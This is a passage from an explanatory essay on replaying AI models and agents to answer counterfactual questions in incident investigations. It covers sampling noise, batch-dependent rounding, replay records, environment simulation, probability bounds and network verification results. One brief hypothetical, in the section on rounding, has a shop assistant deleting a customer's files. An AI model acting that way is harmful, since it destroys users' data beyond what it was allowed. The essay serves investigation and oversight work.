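McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, applied the method to summaries written by students rather than sampled from a model. They inferred the noise that would have led a language model to write a student's summary, then replayed it with a prompt asking for a version that would earn a different score. A setting called β multiplies the noise during the replay, and raising it keeps the new version closer to the student's own words. On one set of summaries, agreement between the scores requested and the scores earned was 0.67 (1 would be perfect), compared with at most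 0.33 for three other methods. Teachers may well find this useful for showing students improved versions of their own work. But the result is about the language model used as a stand-in for the student, and it isn't evidence of what the student would have written.

### Identical requests, different answers

A company can avoid random sampling by always choosing the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding or setting the temperature to zero. There are then no random draws to record, so the same request should always get the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test of this. Its researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's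 birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

These differences come from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves the total at 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

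Small errors like these matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model was choosing between "know" and "have". On one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word differs, the rest of the answer can change too.

Yuan and colleagues blamed the changing order of additions on how a graphics processor (GPU) schedules its parallel work. Thinking Machines quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. A GPU that repeats the same multiplication on the same numbers gets exactly the same result every time. But a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits long sums differently depending on batch size. So the answer one user gets can depend on how many other people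 are using the service.

Yuan and colleagues tested how much the setup matters by running four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One small reasoning model gave diverging answers to over 90% of the problems in a mathematics test when it used BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but to only 2.2% when it used the more precise 32-bit format, FP32. On a harder test of 30 problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. Reasoning models may be especially vulnerable because they write long chains of steps, which give an early difference more time to grow.

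Changing the temperature doesn't avoid the problem, because the token probabilities themselves can vary with the batch. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these probabilities while changing which other inputs were batched with the same questions. They tested four models on chips from NVIDIA and Huawei. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved, and the pattern was similar for every model and chip.

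These shifts can change a replay's output even when the sampler's random numbers were recorded. Suppose a sampler uses one random number per token, and rounding moves the boundary between two tokens by 0.001. The recorded number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling between the old boundary and the new one, which would change the token. If the same chance applied independently at each of 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one change would be about 63%. The risk is lower for text in which most tokens are nearly certain.

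### What determinism costs

Thinking Machines' remedy is to make the order of additions the same for every batch. A GPU carries out each operation with a small program called a kernel. Only three kinds of operation in a language model involve the long sums that cause the variation, and the researchers rewrote the kernels for all three. In the attention step, for instance, standard kernels may split a sum into more or fewer pieces depending on how busy the GPU is. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces, so a sum of 1,000 numbers always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

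The rounding errors remain, but they are now the same on every run. This is enough for a replay, which has to reproduce what the computer did, including its errors.

The new kernels were slower. In a test with a smaller model, a server needed 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with its usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention step. Thinking Machines had put little effort into speed, so the slowdown may be larger than determinism requires.

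Yuan and colleagues reduce the errors instead. Running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, so they propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. That is probably good enough for comparing benchmark scores. An investigator who wants to replay a particular incident is better off using batch-invariant kernels with the same type of GPU and software versions as the original run, since another setup may add the numbers in a different order.

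Without such kernels, batch size is one more noise variable. The company could log the batch size for the actual run, but may not know what it would have been in the counterfactual case. For example, a longer prompt takes longer to process, so it might have shared the server with different requests. The weights don't contain information about how many other customers would have been using the service at that moment, which is a fact about the environment.

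In many investigations, rounding differences won't matter. If an assistant deleted a customer's files, an investigator can replay the altered request at many batch sizes. If the assistant deletes the files every time, she has good evidence that rounding doesn't affect the answer. If it deletes them in only some runs, she needs to know the original conditions, or she can only give a probability.

### State outside the weights

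An AI agent's behaviour also depends on stored information outside its weights. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, describes an agent's state as the user's goal, the conversation so far, any memory or retrieved documents, the available tools, and the current condition of the environment. The software around the model selects from this state to build the text the model receives.

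Suppose the shop's assistant refuses a refund on Monday. Over the next two days, an employee adds a line to its hidden instructions, and the assistant saves a note that the customer is a regular. On Friday an investigator sends Monday's message again, with the same weights and at temperature zero, and the assistant grants the refund. The added line and the saved note have changed the model's input, so the investigator has not repeated Monday's run.

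The input also includes the list of available tools, so removing a tool that the assistant never used could still change what it wrote.

The software that handles the model's output also affects what an agent does. Hydari and Iqbal point out that an agent's path can depend on rules for reading the model's text, retrying after an error, timing out and blocking forbidden actions. If the assistant makes a formatting mistake in a refund request, one version of the software may have it retry, while another passes the case to a human. The customer's outcome would then differ even though the model's first output was the same.

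### Weights that keep changing

The discussion so far has assumed that the weights stay fixed. Byrnes objected to Belrose and Pope that if an AI keeps learning as it works, the results of an experiment on an earlier version may no longer hold for the current one. Belrose replied, in part, that developers could return the AI to an earlier state.

The small network from earlier didn't act on the input (1, 0), because its output was −3 + 0.5 = −2.5. Suppose a developer tests this on Monday, and by Friday the network has learned from its work, which has changed the weight −3 to −0.4. The same input now gives 0.1, so the network acts. Monday's test was correct about Monday's network but gives the wrong prediction for Friday, which is Byrnes's point. Belrose is also right that if the developer saved a copy of Monday's weights, she can still find out exactly what the network would have done on Monday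 with a different input.

A question that spans several days is harder. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the network would still have acted on Friday if a certain customer hadn't written on Tuesday. The weights are now a variable with an equation of their own:

$$\theta_{t+1} = L(\theta_t, x_t, a_t, u_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights at step t, $x_t$ is what the network received, $a_t$ is what it did, $u_t$ is any random number used in learning, and L is the rule for updating the weights. The developer can restore Tuesday's weights, delete the message and rerun the learning. But the network may then do something different on Wednesday, and she would need to know how people would have responded to that. Saved copies don't contain those responses, so if the network keeps learning, uncertainty about its environment also makes her uncertain what its later weights would have been.

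### If the developer had trained it differently

Even in principle, no one can tell from a model's finished weights alone whether it would have misbehaved if its developer had trained it differently, for example without a certain set of documents. Different training histories can produce the same weights.

A model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training example. If the examples are 1 and then 3, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If they are 3 and then 2, it moves to 1.5 and again ends at 1.75. The two finished models are identical, but without their first examples, the first would have ended at 1.5 and the second at 1. Someone who had only the finished weight couldn't tell which of these would have happened, just as the coin's observer couldn't choose between her two models.

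A developer who knows the training history can rerun the training with one thing changed. This takes about as much computation as the original run, but it may be less exact than replaying a single answer. According to Thinking Machines, a common method for computing attention during training has parallel processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, an operation that generating text doesn't require. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which repeatedly training the same network under identical settings produced substantially different weights and outputs.

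Small numerical differences can have large effects during training. Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns from their scores. The scores collapsed partway through when the software that wrote the answers rounded differently from the software that updated the weights and nothing corrected for the mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two matched exactly.

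*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* comes close to addressing a question about training when it compares Llama 3 with a version that its developer had tuned to follow instructions. Replaying the inferred noise through the tuned weights turned a sentence about an Egyptian weightlifter into one about a squash player. The result estimates how the tuned model would have continued the same sentence with the same noise. It can't show how the sentence would have read after different tuning, because the method works only if the second set of weights already exists.

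### A record for exact replay

Hydari and Iqbal explain why a model's output can be replayed exactly. Two copies of a model with the same weights, code and input compute the same probabilities if their arithmetic is deterministic. If their random number generators are also in the same state, they draw the same number and choose the same token. They then start the next step in the same state, so they choose the same token at that step and every later one.

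Before changing anything, an investigator should replay the original run and check that she gets the same text and actions. If she doesn't, her record is incomplete, and she can't be sure that a difference in a later replay comes from the change she made. For an exact replay, the system's owner needs a record of:

- the exact version of the weights and of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens;
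- everything the model received at each step, including hidden instructions, memory, retrieved documents and descriptions of tools;
- the sampler's code and settings, including the temperature, any restriction to the most likely tokens, and the order in which it reads the vocabulary;
- the state of the random number generator at each token;
- the type and number of GPUs, the number format and the software versions, along with the batch at each step if the kernels aren't batch-invariant;
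- the version of the software around the model, including its rules for reading output, retrying, timing out and blocking actions;
- every user message, tool result and clock reading, in order;
- for a model that learns as it works, a copy of the weights from the start of the run, the rule for updating them, and the order of the examples and random numbers used in each update.

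## How far an unknown environment can be simulated or bounded

A complete record lets an investigator replay everything an assistant did. But if the replayed assistant does something new, the record doesn't contain the environment's response. If the environment is software, the investigator may be able to restore a copy and see how it responds. Otherwise she can simulate the response or work out the range of responses that the data allow.

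### Restoring the environment

*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) used restorable environments to find out which of an agent's steps a task had needed. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The method deletes one step from a successful run and executes the rest again from the start, skipping any later action that has become impossible. If the task still succeeds, the step was redundant. If not, the method labels it necessary.

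The order of the deletions matters. Suppose an agent opens a cabinet, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. Deleting only the return trip makes the task fail because the agent is still in the bathroom, but the agent needed to return only because of the pointless trip there. Wen and colleagues test the steps from first to last, so they delete the trip to the bathroom first and then find that the return was redundant too. A small model trained using these labels succeeded on 92.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 86.7% for the best rival method.

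This replay keeps the agent's later actions unchanged. It therefore shows whether those actions would have succeeded without the deleted step, but the agent might have acted differently without it. Wen and colleagues can't test steps that only gather information, such as examining a shelf, so they label them all necessary by default. Deleting such a step leaves the environment unchanged, so the remaining actions still work, even if the agent chose them because of what it saw on the shelf. Finding out what the agent would have done also requires rerunning its network at every step.

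Ordinary software is harder to restore than a text game. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that the state of a sandbox, an isolated system in which an agent can safely run code, includes both its files and the memory of its running programs. Some well-known coding agents reset only the files. If an agent had loaded a table into a running program, restoring the files wouldn't bring the table back, and the investigator would have to repeat every earlier action to recover it.

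Newer systems save more of an environment's state. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes one that captures the state of running programs, including a web browser's memory. But the system closes open network connections when it restores a copy, and its developers don't guarantee that the copy will behave identically if outside services are involved or events arrive at unpredictable times. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to remote services, even those that offer no way to save their state.

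A restored copy must also reproduce the original's noise. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) assumes that a restored state has the same probabilities for what happens next as the original did. That is enough for training an agent, which depends on averages, but not for a counterfactual, since two tosses of the same coin can land differently even though the probabilities are the same. The copy needs the same random seeds and must receive outside events at the same moments.

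*RippleCP* (2026) tested whether saving a checkpoint helps a coding agent recover from a later failure. The experimenters restored one state and continued it twice, once with the checkpoint and once without. They couldn't set the random seed of the agent's model, so the checkpoint could appear helpful in one pair of runs and harmful in the next. Repeating the unstable cases gave them better averages, but couldn't show what any particular run would have done.

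The same tools can isolate the part of an environment that nobody can restore. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes software that saves the conversation, tools and memory just before a user replies, then continues from that point with different replies. The shop could use it to test each reply the customer with the broken kettle might have sent, but not to find out which one she would have sent.

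### Simulating a phone network

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* reports a test of how well a simulator can supply the missing response. The method replays a language model with its recorded noise and infers the noise for a simulator of a mobile phone network. The researchers used a detailed emulator as the "real" network, because nobody can know what a physical network would have done under a different prompt. After each run, they changed the prompt and reran the emulator with the same random seed to get the true counterfactual for scoring the results.

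The agent was Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 wrote 300 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained a request to configure the network and an edited version of that request with, for example, more devices, less traffic or a different rule for sharing capacity. The simulator was a simplified version of the emulator and averaged out rapid changes in signal strength.

On 100 test cases, the researchers compared their own method of answering the edited prompt with two alternatives that ignored the original run and started afresh with the new prompt, one on the "real" network and one on the simulator. GPT-4 then judged which of the three reports best matched the true one.

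| | Simulator with inferred noise | Fresh run of the "real" network | Fresh run of the simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error in throughput (data speed) | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Average error in delay | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Highest correlation with true throughput | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Cases with the best-matching report | 92 | 8 | 0 |

The fresh run of the "real" network had no modelling error, but it came less close to the truth than a crude simulator with roughly the right conditions, because its conditions differed from those of the original run. If a weak signal had slowed the original run, for example, a fresh run would probably have had an ordinary signal and produced speeds that were too high. Similarly, an operator who tries the other prompt the next day is using the real system, but she is testing what the prompt does under new conditions, not what it would have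 done in the original run.

The researchers also varied the quality of the simulator:

| Level | How the simulator models the radio signal |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | It weakens with distance |
| 2 | It also varies slowly, as when obstacles block it |
| 3 | It also fluctuates rapidly at random |
| 4 | All of these, with frequent updates, exactly as in the emulator |

The errors shrank at each level, most between the low and intermediate levels, and then flattened out above zero. At level 4, the simulator follows the same rules as the "real" network, so the remaining error comes from having to infer the noise. Many patterns of signal strength could have produced similar measurements, and the method has to pick among them. Even a perfect simulator therefore doesn't give exact counterfactuals unless somebody recorded the noise.

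A physical network would be a harder test. The simulator and the emulator were versions of the same program with the same single base station, so at level 4 they shared a mechanism as well as probabilities. A simulator of a physical network could match every measured probability and still have the wrong mechanism, as one of the two coin models does. The researchers also left longer exchanges between the agent and the network to future work.

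### A guarantee that needs true counterfactuals

Since the inferred noise is uncertain, the method can draw several values for it and write a report for each. The researchers add a rule for when to stop, so that the set of reports will probably contain at least one acceptable report. A new report enters the set if its quality score is high enough and it isn't too similar to one already there. The process stops once the best report in the set scores above another threshold.

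Conformal calibration, which tunes a method on cases with known answers, sets these thresholds. Suppose an operator will accept a failure rate of 20%, where a failure is a set with no acceptable report, and she has 150 calibration cases. A setting with a true failure rate of 20% would fail in about 30 of them, and the chance of it failing in 20 or fewer is about 2%. If a setting fails in only 20, she therefore has good evidence that its true rate is below 20%. She needs a stricter standard if she tries many settings, because one of them could pass by luck. If none passes, the method returns no set.

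The guarantee is that the failure rate is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration cases. The operator chooses ε and δ. When the researchers used 150 of their prompt pairs for calibration and the other 150 for testing, the measured failure rate followed the target closely.

However, every calibration case needs its true counterfactual report. The researchers produced these by rerunning the emulator with the same randomness, but nobody can rerun a physical network that way. An operator could calibrate on an emulator instead, but her guarantee would then apply to the physical network only as far as the two respond alike. A shop has the same problem, because it never sees how the same customer would have replied to a different message.

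Even with valid calibration, the guarantee holds only on average across many cases like those in the calibration set. It doesn't give the probability that the set of reports contains an acceptable one in a particular case. The experiment also relied on another language model to decide which reports were acceptable.

### Language models as the environment

Few environments have an emulator as good as the one for phone networks, so researchers have tried using a language model to simulate the environment. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) does this without giving the simulating model access to the real databases. In one example, an agent requests a customer's details. The simulating model has only part of the record, so it fills in the rest with plausible data, including a street address, a date of birth and a payment card.

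Simulation works well for training. The open model Qwen3-8B averaged 23.8 on a benchmark of customer service for airlines and shops, and 49.3 after Li and colleagues trained it on simulated episodes.

Invented data do little harm in training because the agent is learning a general skill. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) gives the example of a weather lookup tool. The agent has to learn to pick the right tool, enter the right city and date, and read the answer correctly, and it can learn all this from a false report of rain in Seattle. But to work out whether an agent would have cancelled an outdoor event if it had checked the forecast, an investigator needs to know what the forecast was that day.

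Some simulators handle facts more carefully. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes one that works from logs of the real environment. When it has to supply content that already existed in the real environment but is missing from the logs, it is instructed to produce something plausible and record the uncertainty. An investigator could then see which parts of a replay depended on invented content.

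Developers can also test a simulator against real responses. *MCP-Persona* (2026) infers what state a real tool must have been in before a recorded request, gives that state to the simulated tool, and compares the two responses. Without the matching state, a simulator with correct logic could fail just because its database lacked the right customer. *EnvSimBench* (2026) notes that earlier work on language models as simulators hadn't defined fidelity in a measurable way. It also cites evidence that models predict the results of programs less accurately as the number of connected updates grows, which suggests that simulations may become less accurate over long episodes.

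These tests are most useful for software, where a given request to a database in a given state has one correct response. A simulated customer can pass a similar test by matching customers' average behaviour, without accurately predicting what any particular customer would do.

### Editing what happened

An ordinary world model predicts the result of an action from scratch. The *counterfactual world model* in *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) is also given what actually happened, and predicts how a different action would have changed it.

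This can be much easier, as one of their test games shows. Several agents each try to hit their own target, and they all receive the same score, which is minus the sum of their squared misses. Suppose the score was −50 and one agent missed by 3. Its miss accounts for −9 of the score, so the score would have been −41 if it had hit its target. The agent can work this out even if it can't predict anything about the others. But the calculation is right only because the squared misses are added together and the other agents don't react to what this one does.

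Such a model can be trained on pairs of outcomes that come from different actions under the same noise, but only a simulator can supply these pairs. Where there are none, Kim and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image. They tested this on the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps or ducks to avoid obstacles that appear at random. They run the model backwards from the real next frame to find noise that would have produced it, then run it forwards with the same noise and a different action to get the counterfactual frame.

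The counterfactual model kept the obstacles closer to those in the real frame than an ordinary world model did, with an average error of 2.34 compared with 9.57. Players trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for players trained with the ordinary model, although the rate for the second group varied widely between training runs.

Kim and colleagues point out that several structural causal models can fit the same game. They prove that the choice between them doesn't bias their training method, because training uses averages that are the same in every model. They also prove that, under ideal conditions, running the diffusion model backwards and forwards gives exact counterfactuals for a causal model that fits the data, though not necessarily for the true one.

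This choice determines the answer for a single incident. There is little doubt in the dinosaur game because the obstacles are visible on the screen and don't depend on what the player does. The shop can't see why a customer ignored an email, and a different message might have affected her differently.

### From one answer to a range

Data that can't identify a single answer may still rule some out. Suppose the shop's assistant emailed a customer to ask for a photo of her kettle, and she didn't send one. Large randomized trials have shown that such emails fail 40% of the time and that texts succeed 70% of the time. The shop wants to know whether she would have sent a photo if the assistant had texted her.

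Out of every 100 customers, the email would work for 60 and the text for 70, but the trials don't show how much these groups overlap. The table gives three possible overlaps, all consistent with the trials.

| How the groups overlap | Both work | Only email works | Only text works | Neither works | Chance that a text would have worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The text works whenever the email would | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
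| The two are independent | 42 | 18 | 28 | 12 | 28/40 = 0.7 |
| At least one works for every customer | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 40/40 = 1 |

The customer is one of the 40 people for whom the email failed. A text works for 70 people and the email for only 60, so at least 10 of those 40, and possibly all of them, would answer a text. The chance that a text would have worked for her is therefore between 0.25 and 1, and a larger trial of the same kind could not narrow this range.

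The general rule needs only two probabilities. Let q be the probability of what actually happened, and p the probability of the outcome in question under the alternative action. Then

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p-(1-q)}{q}\right) \;\le\; P_{\text{counterfactual}} \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

With q = 0.4 and p = 0.7, this gives a range of 0.25 to 1. If such emails failed 95% of the time, the range would be 0.68 to 0.74, which is enough to conclude that a text would probably have worked. But if they failed only 5% of the time, the range would be 0 to 1, and we could learn nothing about this customer from the trials. The rarer an event is, the less we can learn from averages about the people it happened to, which is a problem for investigators because they tend to ask about surprising failures.

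The shop can combine this range with exact calculations about its assistant. Suppose the shop calculates from the weights that the assistant would have issued a refund with probability 0.95 after receiving a photo, and never without one. The chance that a text would have led to a refund is then between about 0.24 and 0.95, and all of that uncertainty is about the customer.

### Narrowing the range with assumptions

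An agent usually takes many actions, and each needs its own bounds. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) worked out how to calculate these bounds in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Every value of the noise corresponds to a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and action. With only 10 states and 4 actions, there are $10^{40}$ such rules, and a direct method would have to search over how likely each one is. Lally and colleagues proved that short formulas can always replace this search. The rule for p and q above is one of these formulas.

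To keep the ranges from becoming too wide to use, they make two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability, the condition that Oberst and Sontag proposed. The other, *counterfactual monotonicity*, has two parts:

- What actually happened must be at least as likely in the counterfactual case as it would ordinarily be under the alternative action.
- Anything that could have happened but didn't must be no more likely than it would ordinarily be.

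In the email example, stability has no effect, but monotonicity lowers the top of the range from 1 to 0.7. Monotonicity assumes that a customer who ignored an email is no more likely than other customers to answer a text. That could easily be wrong, since people who never read their email may be especially easy to reach by text. Lally and colleagues allow for this with separate formulas for analysts who want to drop the assumptions.

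Assuming monotonicity can narrow the bounds on a counterfactual probability to a single value. In one example, three outcomes were possible, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second one happened. From a different starting state, only the first and third outcomes would have been possible, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Without assumptions, the counterfactual probability of each could be anything from 0 to 1. Under monotonicity, neither can rise above its ordinary value, and since they must add up to 1, they stay at 0.4 and 0.6. Gumbel-max, the sampling mechanism that many researchers assume for environments too, gives 0.35 and 0.65, and the data don't support either pair over the other.

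The assumptions made less difference in the larger test environments. They reduced the average width of a range from 0.646 to 0.552 in a highly random version of GridWorld, in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and only from 0.140 to 0.138 in a model of sepsis treatment.

### What more data can settle

The email example assumed exact probabilities, but a shop would have to estimate them. Suppose its trials were small and showed only that emails fail between 35% and 45% of the time and that texts succeed between 65% and 75% of the time. Without the extra assumptions, the range for this customer would be 0 to 1. If larger trials narrowed the estimates to 39–41% and 69–71%, the bottom of the range would rise to about 0.21. More data would bring it closer to 0.25 but not above it.

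In October 2026, Lally and colleagues extended their formulas to cover both the uncertainty that comes from limited data, which they call *statistical*, and the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the mechanism, which they call *causal*. In a more predictable version of GridWorld, they estimated the transition probabilities from simulated paths. They then took 100 paths of an agent that often made poor moves and asked how much reward the best policy would have earned in each case.

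| Paths used to estimate the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

A hundred times as much data reduced the width from 215 to 148. Even unlimited data would only have reduced it to 138, so most of the uncertainty remaining with a million paths was causal. These figures depend on the assumptions of stability and monotonicity, and dropping those assumptions could only widen the ranges.

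Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can calculate that the best policy earns 333 on average. The bounds are wide because they apply instead to particular paths on which certain things had already gone wrong.

### The cost of assuming one mechanism

An analyst who picks one mechanism gets a single answer instead of a range, but may rely on it too much. Lally and colleagues tested this by using counterfactuals to choose better actions. For each of 100 observed paths, they found the policy that would have been best if the environment worked by Gumbel-max, and the policy with the highest guaranteed reward across all the mechanisms they considered. They then calculated how each policy would have done under the least favourable mechanism.

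| Environment | Policy for every mechanism in the range | Policy that assumes Gumbel-max |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GridWorld, more predictable | 346 | 304 |
| GridWorld, more random | −81 | −230 |
| Frozen Lake (another grid game) | 37 | 3 |
| Sepsis treatment | 1,660 | −85 |
| Aircraft navigation | −99 | −221 |

The direction of this result isn't surprising, because a policy that maximizes the worst-case reward can't lose a worst-case test when the probabilities are exact. The size of the gap is more informative, especially for sepsis, where relying on the wrong mechanism could turn a large expected gain into a small loss. In other tests, Gumbel-max estimated a policy's average reward accurately, and its policy earned more on average than the cautious one after one disastrous path in the sepsis model.

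The October study found the same pattern when it estimated the probabilities from 100,000 paths. In Frozen Lake, the cautious policies had an average worst-case reward of 34.6, almost the same as with exact probabilities, while the policies that assumed Gumbel-max averaged −4.8.

Lally and colleagues also used their bounds to find the smallest number of actions that would have had to change for a better outcome. In one GridWorld path, the agent ended up in a fire. Changing one action would have kept the agent out of the fire in most cases, but it would never have reached the goal. Changing two would have let it reach the goal in over 60% of cases, even under an unfavourable mechanism. Gumbel-max often underestimated the number of changes needed. An investigator who relied on it might conclude that correcting one mistake would have prevented an accident when two corrections were needed.

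### When the original case stops being informative

As an imagined path moves away from the actual one, what happened can stop being informative about the noise. In *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) showed that under Gumbel-max, the counterfactual probabilities are the same as the ordinary ones if none of the outcomes that were possible in the actual case could have occurred in the imagined one. The result is then a forecast for any patient in that state, though it may look like a statement about a particular patient.

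Whether two outcomes count as the same can depend on how an analyst describes them. Suppose she models the shop's customer with Gumbel-max and records only "photo" or "no photo". The same noise applies to emails and texts, and the chance that a text would have worked is 0.25. If she records "photo by email", "no reply to email", "photo by text" and "no reply to text", emails and texts have no outcomes in common, and the chance becomes 0.7 even though the customer hasn't changed. Without extra assumptions, the bounds are 0.25 to 1 under either description.

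Kazemi and colleagues deal with the loss of influence by considering only imagined paths on which the actual case still affects the probabilities, either at every step or at least once every few steps. This keeps the answer specific to the case, but it can rule out the paths with the best outcomes.

For their bounds, Lally and colleagues assume that the analyst knows which transitions are possible, that there are finitely many states, all of them visible, and that no hidden factor affects several steps at once. These assumptions suit a grid game better than a conversation. For example, impatience that the shop can't see may lead a customer to ignore an email, answer a text rudely and give up after a second question.

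An analyst can calculate bounds without a full diagram of which variables affect which. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (Rossetto and Antonucci, 2026) uses only the partial ordering of causes and effects that the question implies, and proves that the resulting bounds are the narrowest possible under that assumption. But assuming less can't narrow the range obtained from the same data, and the range for the customer with the kettle was already 0.25 to 1.

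## What can be established about inputs never run

The shop can read its assistant's weights, so it may be able to prove something about how the assistant would respond to messages nobody has sent. Even perfect trials left a wide range of possibilities for what the shop's customer would have done, because nobody can read the mechanism behind her behaviour.

Testing some inputs does not establish how a network behaves on the rest. Even a tester who has tried every input except one could miss an extra unit, like h3 earlier, that switches on only for the missing input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that, in the worst case, a verifier that sees only a model's answers needs at least about as many queries as there are inputs. To do better, a verifier has to look inside the network, and the set of inputs needs a short description, such as "every number between 0 and 1".

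### Bounds on a network with two units

The small network from earlier has $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $y = 2h_1 - 3h_2 + 0.5$, and it acts when $y$ is positive. Suppose $x_1$ ranges from 0.5 to 1 and $x_2$ from 0.6 to 1. We want to prove that the network acts on all these inputs.

*Bound propagation* carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network, layer by layer. The total going into h1 lies between 0.1 and 1, so h1 does too. The total going into h2 lies between −0.5 and 0.4, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.4. Therefore y is at least 2(0.1) − 3(0.4) + 0.5 = −0.5.

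Because −0.5 is negative, the calculation doesn't show that the network always acts. It also doesn't show that the network ever fails to act, because it combined the lowest h1, which needs x1 = 0.5, with the highest h2, which needs x1 = 1, and no single input gives both.

We can get a better limit by keeping y as a formula in the inputs. ReLU has a bend at 0, but the straight line that joins its values at −0.5 and 0.4 never falls below it in between. For h2, this line is $\tfrac{4}{9}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.5)$. Since h2 counts against y, replacing h2 with something at least as large can only lower the result:

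$$y \;\ge\; 2(x_1+x_2-1) - 3\cdot\tfrac{4}{9}(x_1-x_2+0.5) + 0.5 \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{10}{3}x_2 - \tfrac{13}{6}$$

The right-hand side is lowest at (0.5, 0.6), where it is 1/6, or about 0.17. So the network acts on every allowed input.

If we had to prove that y never falls below 0.4, this limit would still be too weak. A verifier can then split the problem into two cases, a method called *branch-and-bound*. If h2 is off, y = 2h1 + 0.5, which is at least 0.7. If h2 is on, y = −x1 + 5x2 − 1.5, which is at least 0.5. Both limits are above 0.4, so the claim is proved. The verifier doesn't need to split on h1, since it is on for all these inputs. In a large network, a verifier splits only the cases whose limits are still too weak, but each split can double the number of cases, which is how the problem's NP-completeness shows up in practice.

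### The reach of verifiers in 2026

Researchers have compared verification programs in an annual competition since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a program solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN combines straight-line bounds like the one above with branch-and-bound and runs on a GPU. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its team built in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 3,108.

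| Networks | Number of weights | What each property covers | Solved by the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five readings, such as another aircraft's position | 186 of 186 |
| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Every state of a system with 2–6 variables | 12 of 12 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
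| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to one image | 123 of 200 |

Katz and colleagues studied the collision-avoidance networks in 2017. Some of the verification problems on these networks originally took days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The proofs in the first two rows come closest to answering the safety-relevant questions about all inputs, since they cover whole ranges of situations. This is feasible partly because the networks have so few input variables. The image properties are much narrower because each proof covers only changes to one original image, so a proof about one photograph of a dog doesn't cover another of the same dog. For VGGNet16, those changes range from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks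 Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers have two or three layers and about 1/2,000 as many weights as VGGNet16, yet the winner failed on 77 of their 200 problems. Attention multiplies varying quantities together and passes the results through curved functions, which are harder to bound than the single bend in a ReLU. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, left out those that a simple method could easily solve.

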